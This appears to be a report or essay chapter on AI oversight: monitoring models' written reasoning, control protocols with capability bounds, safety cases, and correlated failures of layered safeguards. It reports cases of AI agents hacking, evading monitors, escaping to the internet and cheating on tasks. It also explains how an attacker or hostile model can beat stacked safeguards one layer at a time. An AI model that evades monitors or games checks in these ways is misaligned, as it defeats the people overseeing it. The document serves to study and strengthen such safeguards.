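Monitoring in ordinary use partly avoids this problem because it covers the behaviour that matters rather than an imitation of it. It can also stop harm while people improve their methods. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks its monitoring of reasoning, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents that hacked Hugging Face, a library of AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with software tools, and inside the company an urgent alert summons staff who can stop the work.

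Catching misbehaviour also gives developers evidence. Taylor and colleagues consider a model's written reasoning among the most convincing evidence for decision-makers, who may be reluctant to delay a valuable product on the basis of a statistic. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* adds that even a detector that persuades few people can help researchers compare ways of removing misbehaviour. They still need a second detector, kept in reserve, to check the result.

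Developers can keep a monitor out of training more easily than most safeguards, because it can work without changing the model. They can use its flags to find and fix the causes of bad behavior without rewarding or penalizing the model's reasoning. For example, if a model cheats because a programming task is impossible, they can fix the task. The indirect selection that Korbak and colleagues describe would remain, but it should usually be much weaker than a penalty applied in millions of training episodes.

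Monitoring a model's written reasoning still misses some cheating. The UK AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, often without reasoning about it in writing. Finding nothing suspicious in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A clear admission there is still strong evidence of a problem.

### Monitoring on the five tests

Monitoring keeps part of its value even when the model knows about it. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to avoid detection, sometimes evaded some of the company's monitors, but almost never a specialised one that could read both its reasoning and its actions. Behavioural tests keep less of their value, because a model that recognises a test can defeat it by behaving well during the test.

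Monitoring works best against misbehaviour that takes a lot of thought, because a model that has to plan for a long time has to write more for a monitor to read. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs in unrelated text. But this advantage is shrinking, as AISI's tests suggest that the length of task a model can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold with Astra.

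Monitoring fails the removal test if nobody acts on the warning, because an alarm doesn't change the model's aims or abilities. Monitoring only the reasoning can also lead to displacement, because a model can misbehave without writing about it.

Selection is the hardest of the five. A monitor keeps its accuracy if developers use it once, to reject models from a process it hasn't influenced. It loses accuracy if they keep building on the models that pass for many rounds, and can lose it much faster if they penalize what it flags. Leaving the monitor out of training is the best protection available, but the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies don't always manage this. Astra's reasoning also became less revealing without any known penalty.

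Monitoring helps most with repair. It can cut the time people take to notice a failure from months to minutes, and it shows them what to fix. But if the developer repairs the model by training it until the alarm stops, they can no longer use that alarm to check whether the repair worked.

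## Control protocols and the assumption of a hostile model

A control protocol treats an AI model as though it wanted to cause harm, and limits the damage it could do. A bank treats its clerks the same way. Because it can't tell which of them would steal if they had the chance, it requires a second signature on large payments and gives nobody the whole combination to the vault. A control protocol protects only while the model isn't capable enough to get around the rules.

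### A promise with a limit

Write $a$ for a model's ability, $g$ for its aims and $b$ for the most ability that a set of restrictions can withstand. A control protocol makes a conditional promise:

$$a \le b \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no catastrophe, for every } g.$$

Training a model to have good aims offers something like the reverse. If $G$ is the set of aims that the developers intended, the promise is

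$$g \in G \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no catastrophe, for every } a.$$

The second promise would be more valuable if anyone could show that its condition is met, because it would still hold as models improved. But unlike the first, it fails if training has gone wrong without anyone noticing.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (an inability argument), is in jail (a control argument) or doesn't steal (a trustworthiness argument). In a control argument, developers assume that some models and users will follow their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, and have to show that the strategy fails. They also have to keep the model's weights secure, because their controls wouldn't apply to a stolen copy.

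Assuming hostility is the cautious choice. If the model turns out to be well behaved, the developer has lost some money and convenience. But the restrictions can also prevent useful work, just as a clerk who may not touch money can't steal any but can't serve customers either. Developers who want useful work therefore usually have to accept a lower $b$.

### Rules the model may know

A capable model may learn about its restrictions from published papers or by running into them. A control argument has to allow for this because the model's best strategy will use whatever it knows. Developers can therefore assume from the start that the model knows the restrictions, and share them with the people who test them. If the restrictions hold up in that test, publishing them should add little risk. A requirement for a second person's approval, for example, can still block a model that knows about it.

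Some rules do need a secret, but the secret can be small and change each time. Suppose a tax office announces that it audits 5% of returns at random and hides only the list of which ones, which serves as the key in Kerckhoffs's sense. Someone who cheats on 20 returns has a 64% chance of being audited at least once, whether or not they have read the announcement.

### Checking the bound

The promise is useful only if developers can show that the model is below the bound. In the method Clymer and colleagues describe, testers list ways the model could cause a catastrophe, then devise safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. To learn whether a model could support itself on the internet, for example, they might test whether it can open an account on a website that pays for small jobs. A model that fails this easier task presumably couldn't support itself either.

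A model might fail a task because it was badly instructed, or because it was hiding what it can do. The testers therefore train it on examples of people doing the task and test it again. If it still fails, that is much better evidence that it can't do the task, but not proof. The model might be able to do the task in a way the examples didn't cover, and a very capable model might resist the training.

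For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want a margin of safety. If a model can do nothing harder than the second easiest of five versions of a task, developers have some room for error in judging whether it can do the hardest. They also require the testers to be about as good as the model at devising strategies. That condition gets harder to meet with every new model, so developers may lose the ability to check a bound while the model is still within it.

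The list of routes to harm can also be incomplete. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) criticises an argument that a model can't do harm by scheming unless it understands its situation and can act unnoticed. The argument didn't show that every route needs both conditions. For example, a model that runs a payment system could openly transfer out all the money. The complete case addressed this gap by examining each route separately and adding controls.

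### How fast bounds expire

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have exceeded the projections again.

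If ability doubles every $d$ months, restrictions that can withstand $b$ will last for

$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{b}{a}\right).$$

A fourfold margin would last 16 months at the first rate and about nine months at the second. Task length is only a rough measure of what a model needs to defeat its restrictions, but the example shows that a developer could easily overestimate how long a bound will hold.

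In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, which had stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

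Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | \$429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | \$168 |

The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models had their cyber safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that they could escape a closely watched environment. But a developer who relied on such a network would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol and failed to stop the next model every time.

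Other limits on what models can do have lasted longer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside company's evaluation, found that success on its hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category. A control protocol needs a separate bound on each ability that could defeat it, because the protocol may fail as soon as one of those bounds no longer holds.

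Claims of total inability have also held up poorly. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of the time seemed "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe in any realistic setting, and said, for example, that those systems couldn't escape to an unmonitored server. In 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledged that the company's models had moved beyond their intended boundaries despite existing controls.

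### Safety cases and stated thresholds

Developers can include a bound in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. For AI, Clymer and colleagues suggest arguing that the chance of a catastrophe during a fixed period is below some limit, such as 0.1%. The approval expires at the end of the period, and auditors can revoke it earlier if new evidence undermines the argument. An expiry date suits a conditional bound because someone has to recheck the condition before anyone keeps relying on the bound.

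Keeping the argument up to date is hard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that AI systems change faster than people can write rigorous documents about them.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who study safety assurance, think that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they point out that an aeroplane is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, whereas safety cases for AI mostly rest on testers having found nothing wrong with a finished model. They warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case only confirms what the company had already decided. Clymer and colleagues proposed having outsiders write a rival "risk case" to guard against one-sided arguments, but Feakins and colleagues reply that the British Ministry of Defence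 considered that idea and rejected it.

OpenAI has moved somewhat closer to the critics' position. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, so the requirement would cover unreleased models. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

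A stated threshold also needs a rule for what happens when a model passes it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reaches its "Critical" level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own limits. In August the company said that it could not rule this out for its upcoming Astra model, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed it only on September 1. In the framework, OpenAI also promises to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the promise is voluntary.

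### OpenAI's containment in November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes which safeguards the company relies on at each stage of a model's life. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the details. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

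In the next stage, OpenAI's own staff use the model, which can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. It still monitors the model but depends less on isolation and more on alignment. OpenAI therefore relaxes the assumption of a hostile model as the model gains access and becomes useful. Anthropic makes the same compromise by relying partly on its models being well behaved.

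Staff can also stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system breaks down. The decision may take much longer. When a research model gained limited internet access on September 20, monitoring caught it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work ran for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

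Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, would evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. A developer with a product to sell has an incentive to be too generous about its own bounds, and these assessments should make that harder.

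### Early systems and the ones people fear most

People who hold the strict view can grant all of this and still count it as little progress. Yudkowsky is concerned about a system far more capable than its makers, above any capability bound they could state. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control and then on trustworthiness as models become more powerful, and they think arguments for the trustworthiness of advanced systems will probably need fundamental research advances. Control would then cover the early systems but stop being sufficient before the later ones arrive.

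Defenders of control reply that the early period is valuable in itself because it gives researchers time and lets them get useful work from models they don't trust. They add that it may also produce evidence, since a model's failed attempt to cause harm would demonstrate the danger better than any argument could.

For the reply to hold, developers have to use the period well. Some of the work should go into raising the bound. If better defences double $b$ every $e$ months, and $e$ is longer than $d$, the restrictions last for

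$$t = \frac{\log_2(b/a)}{1/d - 1/e}.$$

If defences start with a fourfold margin and double every 12 months while abilities double every 4.7, they last about 15 months, instead of the nine they would last without improvement. Models can help improve them. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. Finding flaws also suits an untrusted model, because people can confirm a flaw by reproducing it. Deliberately poor alignment research is harder to spot, and a control protocol doesn't guarantee that the model's work is good.

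Extra months don't help if nobody is looking for a better basis for trust, so the rest of the effort has to go into ways of establishing a model's goals, or into an agreement not to build systems that nobody can control. Developers also have to keep and investigate any evidence of hostility, since training the warning signs away would waste it, and they have to stop at the bound if the replacement isn't ready. A company that carries on regardless delays the failure and makes it worse. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a developer can stop for two weeks, but no company has yet shown that it would stop for as long as the research takes.

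### Control protocols on the five tests

Control protocols hold up better than the other four kinds of measure when the model knows how they work, provided that the testers knew the rules. A control protocol is supposed to work even if the model is hostile, so one that works only because the model hasn't figured it out is inadequate.

The effect of effort depends almost entirely on the bound. More attempts shouldn't help the model much below the bound, but success above it can be cheap and nearly certain, as it was on AISI's network, where it cost \$168.

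A model that can't reach the internet lacks something it needs to cause harm there, so isolation passes the removal test for the routes it closes. Isolation doesn't change the model's aims or abilities, and the routes reopen when staff start using the model for real work or somebody steals the weights.

Selection is a smaller problem for restrictions than for monitoring, because developers don't need to train a model to pass its restrictions. But they do need accurate measurements of the model's ability, and a hostile model could do badly on purpose. If developers use their strongest models to test the restrictions, those models could also find a gap and not report it.

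Repair works well while the model is below the bound, because developers learn what to fix from a failed attempt and can halt the model within a minute of deciding to. Above the bound, they might have no failed attempt to learn from, and two and a half hours could be too long.

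## Whether several imperfect layers add up

Developers rarely rely on one measure. A company may train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its answers, monitor its actions and restrict what it can access, hoping that each layer will catch what the others miss. The protection this gives depends heavily on whether the layers fail on the same cases.

### Holes that line up

The usual picture of layered safety comes from *Human error* (Reason, 2000), by a psychologist who studied accidents. It compares the defences of a hospital or a power station to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident normally happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up.

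Bengio and colleagues suggest layering imperfect safeguards for AI, and compare this to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. None of these works perfectly, but together they can greatly reduce infections. FAR.AI, which estimated the price of jailbreaks, also recommends layered safeguards.

Reason's examples show how layers can fail together. At Chernobyl, the operators switched off one safety system after another. Holes can also come from management decisions made years earlier, such as leaving a ward short of staff, and one such decision can weaken several defences at once. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, and notes that the model directs attention to randomness and away from deliberate action. An attacker can search for a place where the holes already line up.

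### Bumpers

In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman proposed a layered defence against misaligned models, named after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would train a model as well as they could, then audit it with many methods, including tests of its behaviour and studies of its internal activity. If an audit found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again. Monitoring after release would give them more chances to notice a problem.

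The proposal largely does without highly confident arguments for safety, which people who hold the strict view consider essential. Bowman doubts that anyone will soon understand alignment well enough to predict whether a particular attempt will work, but thinks detecting a failure is easier. He doesn't trust any one method to do this, but expects half a dozen, each built to a high standard, to catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in a system about as capable as a human expert. As a small example, Anthropic found partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on programming tasks, and partly fixed this by adjusting the training.

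Bowman also warns that each round of auditing and retraining slightly favours models that the audits miss, as happens with any monitor that developers use to select models. He thinks excellent bumpers might withstand thousands of rounds, but that with only two or three bumpers, a handful of rounds could end in failure. He adds that some misaligned models would try to subvert the bumpers.

He therefore wants researchers who know about every bumper to build a deliberately misaligned model that can get past them all. If they succeed, the bumpers may not be good enough. If they fail, that is only weak evidence of safety, because they can try only a few of the many possible misaligned models.

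### Three layers that each miss one case in ten

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful cases. If they fail independently, all three miss the same case only $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of the time.

Now suppose that 5% of cases defeat all three for a shared reason, perhaps because they are in a language that none of the developers tested. This is correlated failure, in which several measures fail on the same cases for the same reason. Let $s$ be the share of such cases, $r$ the chance that a layer misses any other case, and $n$ the number of layers. If the layers fail independently on the other cases, the share that gets past all of them is

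$$s + (1-s)\,r^n.$$

Three layers might share a weakness that lets 5% of attacks past all of them, while each layer independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% overall, so someone who tests them separately can't tell them from independent layers that each miss 10%. Together, the three layers miss 5.01% of attacks, about fifty times as much as independent layers would. Seven more layers with the same weakness would lower this only to 5.00%. An attacker who finds the shared weakness can use it every time, so the 5% applies only to attackers who don't know about it.

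Bumpers, like a reserve check, protect less the more often developers use them, and they lose protection faster when the audits share a weakness. If every retrained model were misaligned, audits that together missed 5% of them would have about an even chance of passing at least one within 14 rounds, while audits that missed 0.1% would take about 700 rounds to reach the same chance.

### Evidence of shared failures

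Software engineers once hoped that if separate people wrote the same program, the versions would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in the 1980s. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. AI models that write code also make similar mistakes. In one experiment the paper cites, a majority vote among five programs written by different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

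Language models that check other models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as their capabilities improve. Developers may therefore have to rely more on AI checkers as the checkers become less independent.

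Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much this matters for AI agents. The test used 560 actions that a safeguard should block, such as deleting a company's database. The safeguards included language models acting as judges and a list of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
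|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers would do equally well. This number is $\ln P/\ln g$, where $P$ is the share of cases that every layer misses and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, while the rules and the judge together are equivalent to about two.

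A layer that performs well alone may add little to the others. An additional set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. The original rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a field they weren't written for. On a collection of dangerous commands from another team, the rules and judges were only about halfway between independence and complete overlap. Nobody in these tests looked for an action that would defeat both, so the good result for rules and judges may not hold against an attacker.

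Training methods may also fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. They judged that three relatively cheap techniques share five of those conditions: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. All three could fail, for example, if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour.

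Dung and Mai found a more promising pair in debate, where two AIs argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. Between them, the two avoid nearly all the listed failures, though both depend on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on reasoning about the techniques rather than experiments, and nobody has shown that debate and representation engineering work well together.

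### Layered defences under attack

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, a study from November 2026, tested whether layered defences work better than single ones when an attacker can retry. Its layered defence adds safety instructions to every request, then has the model review its own answer in a separate context. The table gives the share of 300 harmful requests on which an attacker succeeded within ten tries.

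| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 74% | 48% |
| Best single defence tested this way | 57% | 16% |
| Layered defence | 45% | 12% |

The combined layers did best on both models, although on Llama their small advantage over the best single defence could be due to chance. They also raised the models' refusal rate by 10 to 18 percentage points on harmless requests written to look suspicious.

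Combining different kinds of defence produced most of the gain. On a fixed list of attacks against Qwen, adding a second set of safety instructions to the first cut the success rate only from 20% to 18%, while adding a review of the model's answer cut it to just under 10%. Both sets of instructions work only while the model obeys them. When attackers could adapt, 73% of the requests that defeated one set also defeated the other.

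An earlier version of this defence had a classifier that decided which requests needed protection. It wrongly cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. The classifier could switch off the other layers, so they couldn't catch the requests it wrongly cleared.

Testing safeguards separately can also make a whole system look safer than it is. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked seven safeguards together on an old, weakly protected model. Without the strongest safeguard, the other six together let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. In separate tests, only 47% of requests had beaten all six, so layering helped less than half as much as those tests suggested.

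When the strongest safeguard was combined with others, about 2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3% when it was used alone. A different kind of attack succeeded against that safeguard 19% of the time, even though it used about a thirtieth as many attempts. Someone who had tested only the first kind of attack would have overestimated the safeguard that provided nearly all of the protection.

The full set of layers also refused 83% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 8% for the model alone. The separate tests had predicted 60%. Some layers changed the request or the model's instructions, and together they caused refusals that none caused alone.

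### Thirty tries or a thousand

In the earlier example, three independent layers each miss 10% of attempts. An attacker who sees only success or failure needs 1,000 tries on average, because each try has to get past all three layers at once. An attacker who can tell which layer stopped each try needs only about 30. About ten tries will find something that gets past the first layer. The attacker then keeps that part and changes the rest until the attempt gets past the second layer, which takes about ten more tries, and does the same for the third.

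| Layers | Average tries without feedback | Average tries with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | about 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 30 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | about 60 |

With feedback, the numbers of attempts needed to beat each layer therefore add instead of multiplying. Lohn (2025) derives the same result for attackers who learn from each attempt in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*. The calculation assumes that changing an attack to beat one layer doesn't make it fail at a layer it already beat. Where it does, the attack will take longer.

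This happened to millions of Wi-Fi routers with an eight-digit PIN. Trying every PIN should have taken 100 million attempts, but IT World Canada reported that a researcher had found a way to find the PIN in 11,000, because a router's replies could show whether half of it was correct. An attacker could find the first four digits in at most 10,000 tries. The last digit is calculated from the others, so the second half took at most 1,000 more. CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) adds that many routers had no proper lockout after repeated failures, which made the attack even easier.

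Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a team that similarly defeated a series of AI safeguards by breaking them one after another.

### Making layers more independent

Different training data should help, since two filters trained on the same attacks will probably miss some of the same new ones, but it isn't enough. Most of the trained safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's system shared no training data, yet requests that got past one still tended to get past the others. This was largely because some requests easily got past the underlying model, whichever safeguard surrounded it.

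Layers can also use different signals. Yang's fixed rules and AI judges failed on different cases, presumably because the rules match exact patterns while the judges assess what an action means. But using a different signal doesn't always make errors more independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared checkers that read models' internal activity with checkers that read their written answers. Pairs of internal-activity checkers wrongly agreed on 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of text checkers. The rate was lower because the internal-activity checkers were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text checkers.

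Using layers from different builders helps less than one might expect. Yang tested a judge from another company and found that it overlapped with the existing judges about as much as they did with each other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a model's provider and architecture as weak proxies for independence. A developer therefore has to measure which cases defeat both layers, preferably by having attackers search for them.

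Hiding which layer acted is the other way to keep the layers' protection multiplying. A system can return the same refusal, after the same delay, whichever layer caused it. The secrecy adds protection here, so the disclosure test applies to it.

It partly passes. An attacker may know that there are three layers and that every refusal looks the same, without knowing which layer stopped a particular attempt. But an attacker with a working copy of the system can run each layer separately and see where an attempt fails. For open-weight models with published safeguards, the thousand tries therefore fall to about thirty. Even a company that hosts its model may reveal more than it intends. If a filter cuts off an answer halfway through, the user can tell that the request got past any check on the input.

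Hiding feedback also helps little when the layers are weak. The November 2026 study repeated its attack on 100 requests without letting the attacker see Qwen's replies. The attacker still succeeded on 41 against the layered defence, compared with 48 when it could read the replies, and the difference could be chance. Most of its advantage came from trying again. The attacker didn't learn which layer had acted in either case, so the experiment doesn't show how much that information would have helped.

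### One adversary and many layers

This arithmetic treats attempts as draws from a fixed set of cases. A capable model that wanted to cause harm would be a single adversary facing every layer at once. It could study the layers, look for what they have in common, and wait until it found a plan that would get past them all. Alotaibi and Ahmed make a similar point about human attackers, since estimates for redundant machines assume that nobody is choosing the cases. If the layers are AI models, they might cooperate with the model they are meant to check, a possibility that Dung and Mai include among their seven conditions for failure.

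Defenders of layers reply that such a model has to succeed at every layer, while a single visible failure can expose it. Bowman argues that a model trying to evade every bumper would face "immense obstacles". It would have to plan harm without showing any sign of it in its written reasoning or internal activity, and tell real opportunities from artificial tests, all while people checked samples of its work.

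The reply is strong when failed attempts are likely to be noticed. The earlier formula for an attacker whose account may close after a failure applies here too, with $p$ as the chance of getting past a layer and $d$ as the chance that a failure exposes the attacker. Someone who can beat three layers one at a time has to do so three times before being exposed, which has probability

$$\left(\frac{p}{p+d(1-p)}\right)^{3}.$$

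The table uses layers that each miss 10% of attempts.

| Chance that a failure exposes the attacker | Success with feedback | Success without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77% | 9% |
| 10% | 15% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

If failures often expose the attacker, even one with full feedback rarely succeeds. If they hardly ever do, the attacker usually gets through.

Lohn considers a much larger attack, in which 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection per attempt. Lohn puts the chance of any breach below 5%, but this assumes that every attacker needs exactly the average number of attempts. If the number varies by chance, the probability of a breach rises to about 99%. With 22 layers it would fall back below 5%, so Lohn's main conclusion that a modest number of extra layers can make up for a huge number of attackers still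 holds. But the layers have to be independent, and the defenders have to repair every broken layer whenever they catch someone.

Getting caught sets back a hostile model more than a human attacker, because a developer who catches one copy of a model can stop every copy, while a banned user can open another account. But the model can avoid getting caught by making no attempt until it expects to succeed. It might plan from published descriptions of the layers, leaving no failed attempts for anyone to notice. Waiting would still delay the harm, and the developer could use the time to add layers that the model hasn't read about.

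A more capable model is likely to need fewer failures to get past the safety layers. Bowman accepts that bumpers will probably stop being enough once models are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because such models might find ways past them that no human tester would think of. He hopes that by then developers will have well-behaved systems of roughly human ability to help them find something better.
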